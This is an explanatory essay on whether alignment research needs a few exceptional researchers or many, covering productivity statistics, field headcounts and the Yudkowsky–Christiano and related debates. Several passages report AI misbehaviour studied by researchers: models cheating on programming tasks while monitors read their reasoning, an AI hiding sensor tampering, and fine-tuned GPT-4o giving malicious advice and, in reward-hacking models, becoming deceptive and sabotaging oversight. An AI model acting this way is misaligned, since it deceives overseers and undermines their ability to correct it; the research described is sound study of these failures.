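# Does alignment need a few exceptional researchers or many? Heavy-tailed research productivity and its implications

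## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

A funder who wants to speed up research on AI alignment can find ten outstanding people and support them for years, or train a thousand competent ones, mostly through fellowships, in which a newcomer spends a few months on a project under an established researcher. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg's December 2026 survey of projects at four such programmes, likens each project to a bet on where the field should train its next researchers. People who know the field well disagree about which is the better use of the money, and some think adding a thousand people would do harm.

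Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people checking their work. It is one part of AI safety research, which also covers deliberate misuse and the security of the systems.

### Conceptual and empirical research

Conceptual alignment research is the attempt to state the alignment problem correctly or find new approaches to it, and researchers get little quick feedback on this work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, posed a well-known example in 2021. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but a person looking at the screen would say it is still there. If training rewards the answers that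 human judges believe, it will reward "the diamond is there". ARC's problem is how to train the AI to report what it knows instead. An experiment can illustrate the difficulty, but someone still has to think of a training method that would work where the judges are wrong.

Empirical safety researchers train, test, measure or inspect actual AI models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some researchers study whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour by reading that reasoning. They might give a model programming tasks that it can pass by cheating, collect the runs in which it cheats, and count how often a second model detects the cheating from the written reasoning alone. This gives them a result, expressed as a percentage, within days or weeks.

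People disagree about where alignment ends and the rest of safety research begins. In June 2026 Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, wrote that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability. They listed ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered people at universities or on their own, and probably a new organisation named Sequent. They classed capability tests, policy and much else as indirect work. They didn't call that work a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. A commenter beneath *PSA* put the number doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred, counting people who study how current models generalise, how to supervise them and what goes on inside them. Another commenter asked why the list included research on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, but not similar work on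 present-day models. Much of the gap between "almost nobody" and "a few hundred" comes from disagreement about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones.

The three main positions on whom to recruit reflect that disagreement. Some people think that the obstacles to alignment are mainly conceptual, that a handful of exceptional researchers will have to remove them, and that thousands more would help little or get in the way. Others reply that empirical safety research is largely engineering and parallelizable, meaning that many people can work on it at the same time and finish it sooner. Still others think that the limit is the number of research leads, people who can set a research direction and supervise others in it.

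### How many people do the work

The latest systematic count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), lists 67 active organisations in technical AI safety research, with 604 full-time equivalents between them (two people working half time count as one). About 500 more work on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had put technical staff at about 300 in 2022, and now fits a growth rate of 21% a year. At that rate, there would be about 770 by the end of 2026.

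The 604 people counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* include those working on security, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and evaluations, as well as alignment in the narrow sense, and most do empirical work. The active organisations that the analysis lists under "agent foundations" (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) or theoretical research have 12 people in total, about 2% of the 604. This undercounts conceptual researchers, because each organisation gets a single label and the theorists at Google DeepMind are counted in a broader category, but even several times 12 would be a small group.

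All of these numbers are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its figure for each organisation on an intuitive guess, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noticed that the new figures for past years were all higher than the old ones, and suggested that the present total might be too low by 50 to 100%, which would put the true figure between about 900 and 1,200. The author's reply somewhat weakens this argument. The new method assumes each organisation has had its present staff since the year it was founded, which alone inflates the figures for past years.

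Safety staff are hardest to count at the large AI companies. The analysis gives OpenAI 15 people, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. Six months later, Olson (2026) published a different count in the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's short summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. The two counts probably define safety staff differently, since OpenAI is unlikely to have expanded its safety staff thirteenfold in six months. Mentat also criticizes the column for not defining its measure.

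On any of these figures, a thousand new researchers would nearly double the field or more than double it, while ten would add one or two per cent. Past projects give no obvious target for the number of researchers either. A comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compared the Apollo programme, which involved roughly 400,000 people, with the law of universal gravitation, which one person discovered.

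### Heavy tails and top shares

The case for the ten outstanding people usually starts from the statistical fact that research productivity varies greatly between researchers. Adult height, by contrast, varies little, and no one is three times as tall as the average. If the men of a country average 176 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest 1% average about 195 cm and account for about 1.1% of the men's combined height.

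A few researchers write far more papers than most. Lotka's law, an old rule of thumb, says that for every hundred authors with a single paper, about 25 have two and one has ten, and the pattern continues up to authors with hundreds. In a heavy-tailed distribution like this one, very large values are common enough for a few cases to make up much of the total. The top share is the fraction of all output that the top 1%, or the top 10%, of people produce.

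Two heavy-tailed distributions come up again and again in this debate. A quantity X has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve:

X = e^(μ + σZ)

Here Z is a draw from the standard bell curve, μ sets the typical level, and σ (sigma) sets the spread. Lognormals arise when many independent factors multiply. Suppose a good paper takes eight steps, from choosing the question to writing up the answer, and output is the product of how well a person does each. Somebody who is 20% better than a colleague at every step will produce about 4.3 times as much (1.2⁸). If output were the sum instead, the advantage would stay at 20%.

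The other distribution is the power law, in which the fraction of people whose output exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest possible value and α (alpha) sets how fast the tail thins out. With α = 2, doubling the bar always leaves a quarter as many people above it, however high the bar already stands. In a lognormal each doubling removes a larger proportion than the one before, so at the far extreme a power law has more giants.

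For the lognormal there is an exact expression for the top share. The most productive fraction p of people produce

Φ(σ − z)

of the total, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve (the proportion of cases below a given point) and z is the point that only a fraction p of cases exceed. For the top 1%, z is 2.33. The reasoning is short. To get shares of output one has to weight each person by what that person produces, and weighting a bell curve by e^(σZ) gives another bell curve of the same shape, moved σ to the right. The top share is the part of the moved curve that lies above z. When σ is zero everybody produces the same amount, the curve stays where it was, and the top 1% produce 1%.

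| σ | Person at the 99th percentile, compared with the median | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times | 3% | 22% |
| 1 | 10 times | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 105 times | 37% | 76% |

All three rows describe heavy-tailed distributions in the mathematician's sense, which requires only that the tail thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. Every lognormal meets this definition, whatever its σ. Yet a manager would treat the people in the top row very differently from those in the bottom one. The top 1% can even hold a larger share in a thin-tailed distribution than in a heavy-tailed one. The positive half of a bell curve centred on zero has a thin tail, but its top 1% hold 3.6% of the total, slightly more than in the lognormal with σ = 0.5. Power laws vary just as widely, with the top 1% holding about 5% when α is 3 and about 22% when α is 1.5.

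This also means that σ has to be estimated from data, since multiplying many factors does not by itself make output highly concentrated. For example, if output is the product of two independent abilities that each vary as IQ scores do, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top 1% of researchers produce less than 2% of the total.

### Four claims that need separating

People who argue for quality over numbers tend to run four claims together.

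The simplest claim is that output is concentrated, meaning that a few researchers write much of what a field publishes or receive a large share of its citations. Anyone with a good database can check this by counting papers or citations.

Counting papers cannot establish the separate claim that ability is concentrated, because equally able researchers can have very unequal careers. If one of two equally good young researchers happens to work on a question that becomes fashionable, that person may get the better job, then the better students, then the larger grants, and after twenty years have ten times as many papers. Sociologists of science call this process cumulative advantage, in which early success brings resources and attention that cause further success.

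Another claim is that able researchers can be identified in advance. Ex post performance is what people turned out to achieve, and ex ante performance is what could have been predicted beforehand. A funder can act only on ex ante performance. Suppose a funder's ratings of candidates follow a bell curve, and r is the correlation between the ratings and the logarithm of what the candidates later produce. The top-share formula then becomes Φ(rσ − z) for the share of total output produced by the highest-rated candidates, so imperfect foresight has the same effect as a smaller σ. If σ is 2 and r is 0.5, the top-rated 1% produce 9% of the output, while the 1% who turn out best produce 37%.

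How much this matters to the funder depends on the size of the candidate pool. Suppose 100,000 people could do the work, output is lognormal, and the average person produces one unit. With σ = 2, the ten who turn out to be most productive produce about 4,300 units, more than four times as much as a thousand people picked at random. With σ = 1, they produce about 330, a third as much as the thousand. If σ is 2 but the funder's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with results, the ten best-rated candidates also produce about 330, so either change is enough to make the thousand the better choice.

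Concentrated output alone doesn't support the quality argument. A funder who backs the ten is also betting that the differences in output come from the researchers themselves, or at least from something that will still be there after the grant, and that the selection process can detect those differences.

The fourth claim, that other people add little, is stronger still, and none of the others implies it. Even with σ = 2, the bottom 99% of researchers produce 63% of the total. To dismiss their contribution, one has to deny that research output adds up the way these sums assume. Perhaps a thousand modest results never amount to one deep one, or newcomers take up the time of the few people who could have found it. An extra competent person could also add more than their own output suggests, if the best researchers are waiting for experiments that nobody has had time to run.

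## The case that alignment needs a few exceptional researchers

The idea that most extra researchers would add little to alignment came largely from people doing conceptual work, who looked at the field and concluded that most of it was failing to address the problem. It did not begin with statistics about scientific output.

### Recognising real progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wrote the bluntest version of this case in 2022. His *AGI Ruin* gives 43 points on why he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work, will probably kill everyone. Most of the points are technical, but points 38 to 41 are about the people trying to prevent this outcome.

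These arguments rest on Yudkowsky's earlier claim that nobody can learn from failed experiments with an AI strong enough to kill everyone, because the first serious failure is also the last. In most sciences, an experiment eventually shows that a wrong idea fails, and the field drops it. Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. He says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work. He compares this with the history of neural networks, most of which used a fragile function called the sigmoid for decades, until researchers found that a much simpler one, max(x, 0), worked far better. On this view, the field lacks a few good ideas, and a lot of diligent work with the wrong ones won't make up for that.

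In point 38, Yudkowsky writes that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper about it. Someone who can get funding that way has little reason to start on something harder and probably fail. He also thinks the field could not recognise real progress if somebody made it, so he expects that another billion dollars would produce "mostly noise", which would drown out whatever progress people were making elsewhere.

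In points 39 and 41, Yudkowsky describes who could do better. He worked out the difficulties without anyone arguing him into them, and he has little hope for people who needed the argument. He says that reading his list and agreeing with it does not make someone a core alignment researcher, because a core researcher must have been able to write it unprompted. He expects some of his own analysis to be wrong and thinks that finding the mistakes takes the same ability. He connects this ability with "security mindset", a computer security term for the habit of asking how a system could fail, but he doesn't know how to teach it. He says he tried very hard to find a replacement for himself and failed.

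Yudkowsky argues in point 40 that paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each to work on alignment would not help. People who did brilliant work in a field with quick feedback may not do it in a field without any, and they may have chosen the first field because their talent would be easy to see there. Most of them probably also lack the ability he is looking for, because it is rare. He says they couldn't tell good alignment work from bad, and the funders couldn't either unless he evaluated everything himself, which he doesn't have the stamina to do.

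He concedes that very talented people in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading have a better chance than a random person. He would also have slightly more hope if funders kept the promise of large payments to anyone who has already produced good work separate from advance payments to people who might produce some. A prize for finished work removes the need to predict who will succeed, but somebody still has to judge the entries, and by his own account the field can't do that.

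In point 43, Yudkowsky writes that in the worlds that survive, half of the people who were going into string theory moved to alignment instead and made real progress there. So he thinks the problem has room for more than a handful of people, but that very few of those who have come to work on it can contribute.

Paul Christiano, whose organisation ARC posed the stolen diamond problem, replied point by point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He concedes part of point 38. He writes that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people drift towards whatever is most tractable, and that few researchers focus effectively on the technical problems that matter most. He adds that scientists usually choose problems just within reach, whereas people work on alignment because it is important, and nobody has made sure that it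 can be solved.

Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but says Yudkowsky wrongly infers from this that nobody can learn anything from experiments beforehand. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions that they can't yet answer. Companies can build powerful AI without solving any of these, which makes the institutional problem much worse but, in Christiano's view, has less effect on the scientific problem. If he is right, ordinary research and development, in which many people try things and drop what fails, has a good deal to offer.

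He also says that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. He makes this point about research that AI systems might propose, but it applies to human researchers too. If it holds for alignment, a funder does not need Yudkowsky's abilities to recognise someone who has them. It probably holds least well for conceptual work, where a proposal can look sound until someone finds a counterexample.

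Christiano gives Yudkowsky no special authority on how science works. He says society has spent very little total effort on alignment, so the failures of one small institute, MIRI, are weak evidence of how hard the problem is. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, but Christiano thinks it would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He recalls two of Yudkowsky's older predictions, that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson and that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. The second is close to what Yudkowsky believes about alignment, and it turned out badly, since the companies in Olson's count employ thousands of people.

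Christiano also rejects the test in point 41. He says ARC's report on the diamond problem describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of the ten are not in that list. He regards *AGI Ruin* mainly as rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize. A commenter on Christiano's reply had written a private list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, much of which matched Christiano's, but had not published it. This is small evidence that researchers don't publish everything they are able to write. The same commenter could think of no other field with a rule like Yudkowsky's; climate scientists, for example, aren't expected to have discovered climate change for themselves.

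ARC's report is good evidence that Yudkowsky was not the only person who could find such difficulties, but weaker evidence that many people can, since ARC was a handful of researchers. Christiano also does not answer the point about hiring geniuses. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats the two men as representatives of two camps and places most industry safety staff in Christiano's camp.

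### Whether researchers stack

Some alignment researchers argue that even if a funder could find several people of the right kind, their work wouldn't "stack", meaning that four of them wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time that one would take.

Their evidence is the record of five research leaders. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's research programmes do not help each other. John Wentworth, who works mostly on theory, arrived later and did not really speed up either of them. Adam Shimi did not speed up any of those three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work does not overlap with that of the other four. A leader sometimes finds one or two people who think alike, and with their help and good administrative support might work about twice as fast. But a newcomer with enough vision to lead usually starts in a new direction. At least one person tried several ways of getting research leaders to work together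 and failed, but allowed that others might succeed.

Those who make this argument don't fault researchers for pursuing their own directions, since Newton and Einstein did the same and later generations followed them. There are a great many possible approaches to alignment, and few people have an intuition that leads anywhere plausible. Two people who do are unlikely to have the same one.

In a deliberately crude model, every visionary's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first visionary started, whether there is one or a hundred. Those 30 years are serial time, which more people can't shorten because each step depends on the last.

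Real approaches would differ in length, so extra visionaries would help somewhat by raising the chance that one of them is on a short path. For example, if each path is equally likely to take any time between 20 and 40 years, and n visionaries start together, the expected wait until one of them finishes is

20 + 20/(n + 1) years

One visionary takes 30 years on average, four take 24, and nineteen take 21. If the work divided perfectly, four would take 7.5 years.

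This result weakens the case for putting all the money into finding more exceptional people, because in the model they add almost as little as everybody else once the first few have started. But if a good team of helpers doubles one visionary's speed, the expected wait falls from 30 years to 15. No number of unassisted visionaries can match that, since even the shortest path takes them 20 years. The doubling is only a guess, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to hire competent assistants for the field's existing leaders.

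Critics of the model object to the assumption that every path works. They think it more realistic that most directions lead nowhere and that nobody knows which until someone has gone and looked. Extra people then raise the chance of success, even if they don't bring the date forward much. If each direction independently has a probability q of working, the chance that at least one of n directions works is

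1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, the chance that at least one explorer succeeds is 40% with ten explorers and 92% with fifty. On this view, the number of explorers matters a great deal, provided they go in different directions.

People also disagree about how many could explore in this way. Some who have talked to many newcomers say that most have research intuitions of their own but believe they must fit somebody else's idea of alignment research to get paid. Other newcomers feel, for vague social reasons, that they aren't allowed a direction of their own. Turning an intuition into an agenda that other people can follow takes time and skill, but using it to guide one's own work is much easier. If this account is right, funders have helped create the shortage of visionaries and could help reduce it.

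People who doubt stacking also speculate that the approaches that work might occur only to a second generation of researchers, who grew up with the partial successes and failures of the first, as has often happened in mathematics and physics. This too would give newcomers a larger role, since somebody would have to train them before anyone could know which of them were exceptional.

### Ten thousand people or twenty

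Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supplied most of the money for this research in 2022. That year, some of its members publicly argued about whether AI safety should grow to many times its size.

The advocates of growth thought that the pessimists were judging the field too early. By their count, about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from around five a decade before. (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses a higher figure, about 300, but the argument is the same.) In a mature science, they said, thousands of researchers work for decades for each one who makes an important breakthrough, so it was unsurprising that 150 people had not solved alignment. They wanted tens of thousands of researchers. They also warned against trusting researchers' own estimates of how far away a solution was. Wilbur Wright once thought that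 powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane.

The sceptics answered that people don't usually solve hard problems this way. A company with a difficult technical problem gives it to its best people, with plenty of support, rather than to 10,000 employees. One of the sceptics' examples was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which they thought would have been less successful with 10,000 staff. FTX collapsed later that year in one of the largest frauds in American history, so it is now a weak example of what small teams can achieve.

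The sceptics' better argument was that no one understood the alignment problem clearly enough to divide it among 10,000 people. Without that understanding, a large group would need some other way to judge who was doing well, and the sceptics expected it to settle on measures that had little to do with solving the problem. They compared this with cognitive psychology, where researchers learned to produce statistically significant results but, in the sceptics' opinion, the whole field had yielded less insight than Daniel Kahneman did by himself while he was actively publishing. They had also heard leading alignment researchers complain that newcomers were taking up their time and making their surroundings worse for thinking.

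The advocates replied that they had always meant hundreds of small groups, plus people working alone, rather than a single organisation of 10,000. Each person would have the ordinary number of colleagues. They pointed out that cities produce more inventions than villages and that the field had surprisingly few research agendas, so more people should lead to more agendas and a better chance that one was right.

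This changed the argument, because a thousand small groups can avoid the bureaucracy of one large company. The sceptics had two answers. First, start-ups can roughly measure their success by the money they make, at least in the long run, so outsiders know what to aim at. Alignment has no similar measure, and the sceptics thought many newcomers had ended up making AI more capable and calling it alignment. Second, separate groups can still copy one another. In 2020, more countries than in any earlier pandemic could have tried their own approach to COVID-19, but most adopted similar policies within weeks, though Sweden avoided lockdowns. Hardly any allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines faster.

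The comparison is loose, because a three-person research group may not fear blame the way governments do. It fits better if the groups all depend on the same funders. Most of the money came from one movement, so even a hundred organisations might have had to please the same few people.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the movement's growth had produced new research agendas. The sceptics thought that fewer promising ones had appeared over the previous five years, even though the movement had grown a lot. When someone pointed to an explosion of new research groups, they agreed that the groups existed but saw basically no new agendas among them. They regarded even ARC's work on the diamond problem as a new version of something Christiano had been doing five years earlier. The advocates countered that pessimists tend to find every new idea unpromising, that new arrivals had learned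 to defer to established researchers, and that later recruits could join existing agendas, whereas the first ones had to invent their own. Nobody in the exchange had data that could distinguish between these explanations.

By the end, the sceptics accepted that a research field could take a form that copes much better with growth, and the advocates accepted that alignment did not yet have that form and could not usefully absorb 10,000 people. They still disagreed about whether to recruit first or fix the field first.

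### Why researchers choose easy problems

The sceptics predicted that a bigger field would chase the wrong measures. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, thinks this has largely happened. He compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks they work on easy problems rather than the ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

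He explains how this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Alice and Bob are new computer science graduates who get a few months' funding to try alignment. Alice works on ARC's diamond problem. After some months she understands why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. Anyone can see that he is making progress on something, but it is hard to measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

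A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and at each yearly review 90% of those on easy problems continue but only 30% of those on hard ones do. After three reviews, about 36 people remain on easy problems and one on a hard problem, though nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter. With 1,000 newcomers, about 365 remain on easy problems and 13 or 14 on hard ones. The proportion is just as bad, but the field has gained a dozen people where it needs them. This selection alone doesn't show that growth does harm. The 365 would also have to get in the way of the 14, perhaps by winning the grants or setting the standard for what counts as good work.

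Wentworth thinks many researchers also turn away from the hard part before selection can act. His example is Carol, who studies the diamond problem and notices that sensor tampering is a serious threat. She briefly wonders whether she could do without accurate feedback from the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she explains that the easier version is a useful step, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest.

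The weak point of this argument is its premise that most of the field is looking in the wrong place. Wentworth assumes this, refers doubters to arguments elsewhere, and says he isn't trying to convince them. He also acknowledges that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones, so the story of Alice and Bob can't establish that the field is mistaken, only explain how it could be. It is unsettled whether Bob's own subject, debate, is a mistake. Nguyen and peterbarnett, who judge the field about as harshly as Wentworth does, still counted some research on debate as direct work. The account of Carol has a further problem. If every reason for working on an easier problem may be a rationalisation, a researcher with a good reason has no way to show it.

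Wentworth proposes recruiting different people. He blames the effective altruism movement's student clubs, which he says have supplied most newcomers in recent years and which attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He has seen other people make progress on the hard parts, most notably physicists. He thinks researchers need roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. The doctorate itself doesn't matter, and Wentworth has only a bachelor's degree. But he tried to train people to this level and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

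The evidence for physicists is limited. Wentworth relies on his own experience and on the sort of people who attended ILLIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Those people had already chosen to spend time on the subject, so they are weak evidence of how the average physicist would do.

Wentworth's bar is also lower than it sounds. Universities in the United States alone award well over a thousand physics doctorates a year, or more than 10,000 in a decade. If one in twenty of the recipients were suitable and willing, the field would gain over 500 recruits, nearly as many people as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted in all of technical AI safety. His argument is against the present recruits, and it is compatible with a much larger field.

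### How much the typical researcher matters

The wish for a separate community makes more sense alongside the claim that typical researchers have much more influence than the best ones over which ideas a field adopts. If most people in a field understand statistics poorly, they will read, cite and teach studies with bad statistics. The few who see the problem can complain, but they are outnumbered. A small community of unusually able people could then outperform an entire field, because its typical member would be a better judge of ideas.

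The usual example is the replication crisis, in which psychologists and others found that many published results in their fields did not hold up when someone repeated the studies. People had warned for decades about the statistical practices behind it, but the practices did not change. In the late 1950s, for example, one critic pointed out that journals were leaving out studies with no significant result, so readers saw a misleading selection. Those who hold the view add that students in fields with poor replication rates average about one standard deviation or more lower in IQ than students in fields with good ones.

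Critics offered other explanations for the same history. Some thought that heads of laboratories have far more influence than the typical researcher, since they decide what their staff work on and what counts as acceptable practice. Others blamed incentives. One recalled a researcher who knew before the crisis that the field's foundations were shaky and carried on anyway, because that was how the game was played. A cleverer person in the same job would have faced the same choice. The gap in IQ proves little, because the fields with poor replication also study noisier things, since people are harder to measure than planets.

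The most useful objection is that typical researchers do harm mainly where telling good work from bad takes the same skill as doing it. Median engineers copy the best engineers because they can see whose machine works. Similarly, a team that builds a better monitor for catching AI misbehaviour can show that it catches more, and others will copy it even if they couldn't have invented it. Someone with a better statement of the alignment problem has no comparable result to show. This suggests that the argument is strongest for conceptual research, which on the available counts is a small part of AI safety.

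It's also unclear that a small community escapes the problem, since it will do better only if its typical member is better. Defenders reply that a few leaders can personally choose the members of a small group, while incentives that nobody controls shape a large field. But social psychologists also decide who becomes a social psychologist, and that didn't protect their field from the problem. Some readers also distrusted the theory because it made its own audience, the members of a small online forum, look wiser than the universities.

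### Which people count as exceptional

The people making these arguments all favour exceptional researchers, but they would not choose the same ones. Wentworth would want to recruit a physics postdoc who reads about the diamond problem, sees a way in and starts work. Yudkowsky would say the postdoc has already failed the main test, because someone else had to point out the difficulty. At best, he would count the postdoc among the talented young people whose chances he rates above a random passer-by's. People who doubt stacking would ask whether the postdoc has a new direction to pursue. If so, the postdoc is another visionary, who will probably speed up nobody else. If not, the postdoc may be more useful assisting someone who has one. The sceptics of 2022 cared more about the setting, and would want the postdoc in a small, well-supported team.

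A funder's spending would therefore depend on which argument it accepted. Yudkowsky's argument favours separating prizes for finished work from grants made in advance, and the prizes would need a competent judge. The argument about stacking favours funding many separate directions and supporting each well. Wentworth's argument favours recruiting from physics departments, possibly in large numbers.

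The arguments also depend less on heavy tails than people often assume. None of them includes an estimate of how much more the best alignment researchers produce than the others. Yudkowsky and Wentworth describe something closer to a threshold, below which people contribute almost nothing to the central problem. Such a threshold could exist even if everyone above it were equally productive. Neither writer would expect publication counts to show who was above it; Bob, for example, has more papers than Alice.

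## The case that empirical safety work can use many people

In November 2021 Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* to recruit engineers. He said that Anthropic would always have liked more researchers, but that a lack of great engineers limited its safety work. Several other safety organisations had told him the same. Theorists, by contrast, worried about a shortage of people with the right ideas.

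### Why experiments need engineers

Jones starts from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before then, people in AI safety could do little more than predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. GPT-3 was weak, but Jones thought it might already have some of the faults of later systems, and that fixing them in GPT-3 might help people fix them later. Experiments on a model like this need custom software, often hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had learned to work on software that large.

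He wanted engineers to do more than tidy up after researchers. In an older kind of laboratory, a researcher builds a rough prototype and an engineer makes it work properly. With large models, even the prototype takes serious engineering, so Anthropic drew no firm line between the two jobs. One of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the code that lets programs on different computers call each other, and some of its purest engineers spent weeks looking at learning curves, which show how a model improves during training.

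Jones asked his readers whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. His example was PyTorch, a free collection of code that researchers use to build and train models. Jones liked this test because it was very close to what he and his colleagues did all day. It doesn't require an original idea about alignment, whereas Yudkowsky wanted people who could have written his list of dangers unprompted. Jones also asked people he met for their thoughts on AI and the future, and hoped for a nuanced answer. He told a programmer with almost no knowledge of machine learning that anyone familiar with calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough in a few months.

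Most programmers would still fail the test. Jones insisted that people be great software engineers and easy to get on with. One reader was surprised by the shortage, because effective altruism meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be mostly software engineers. Jones replied that many of them didn't know Anthropic needed them, many had the wrong kind of experience, and Anthropic wanted "very, very good" ones. When another reader asked what "great" meant, he said that he and several other engineers had tried hard to define it and failed.

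So Jones, like Yudkowsky, was looking for a rare ability that he couldn't fully describe, and they partly disagree about which skill is scarce. But a funder would find Jones's engineers much more easily, because the software industry has been hiring and assessing programmers for decades, and anyone can run the code in a pull request to see whether it works.

The shortage that Jones described may also be over. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, says that plenty of extremely talented engineers now want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and that anyone who turns down a job there will be replaced by someone just as good. If so, a funder who trains a thousand more applicants for the same jobs will add very little labour. Halberstadt still wants safety-minded people to apply, because the replacement wouldn't care about existential risk and might spend the time hiding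 faults in current models. That argument is about who gets the jobs and has little to do with how many people apply.

### How an experiment divides

Jones explained why a laboratory needs engineers. The broader case for a much larger field is that researchers can experiment on current models, divide an experiment among several people, and have others check the results. A competent person can therefore contribute without having a new vision of alignment.

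*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, gives examples of these parts. It followed up a strange discovery by another group, which had trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues tested whether other kinds of bad training had the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Together with a dataset of good code and one of insecure code, this made 26 datasets. They trained GPT-4o on each dataset three times, and all 78 training runs could run in parallel.

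To measure the results, the researchers asked each model 44 questions. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers against written criteria, and the researchers read a sample of the worst-scoring ones to check the grader.

They also looked inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after the bad training and turned each one up. Ten controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, above all one they named the "toxic persona". They also found that training on only 200 harmless examples stopped a model trained on insecure code from giving malicious answers.

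One person could have written the questions about cars while a second built the grader and a third trained the autoencoder. Some of the findings also came from patiently trying variations. When the researchers trained models directly on wrong answers, prior safety training made little difference. When they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some answers and not others, models without safety training became much more misaligned than those with it. This finding didn't require a new theory of alignment, though someone had to think the comparison was worth making.

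Other steps had to come in order. Nobody could look for the features behind the misbehaviour, or test a cure, before there were misbehaving models. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the limit that this sets. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, n people finish

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one person. If s is 20%, five people are 2.8 times as fast and fifty people are 4.6 times as fast. No number of people can be more than five times as fast.

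This limits the size of a team more than the size of a field, because the forty-five people who would add so little to one team can start other projects. Separate teams can also divide the labour simply by publishing work that others build on. Wang and colleagues took their 44 questions from the group that discovered emergent misalignment, and their coding tasks came originally from a third group.

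Checking the results is harder than it sounds, because people can check a result only against the measure somebody chose. Wang and colleagues called an answer misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. A model that said it wanted more power didn't count. Models they studied that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed no broad misalignment, but became more deceptive and inclined to sabotage oversight. A team that used only the 44 questions could have passed these models as safe. More people running the test wouldn't have helped unless one of them thought to test for something else.

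### Alignment as a machine-learning problem

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a more ambitious case in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expected the same of alignment. This made him sceptical of ARC's mathematical work and more sceptical of MIRI's.

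Aschenbrenner thought that hardly anyone had seriously tried the alternative. He counted about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 machine-learning researchers, 30,000 of whom had attended a single conference in 2021. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees worked on how to align systems too capable for people to supervise reliably. He drew almost no conclusion from the lack of progress so far, because the same amount and quality of effort would not have built GPT-4 either.

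The research he most wanted more of was partly conceptual. He praised a method for detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on people to say which answers are true. Its inventors had asked what might still work on a system that knows more than its supervisors, a question close to ARC's about the stolen diamond, and then tested their answer on the models they had.

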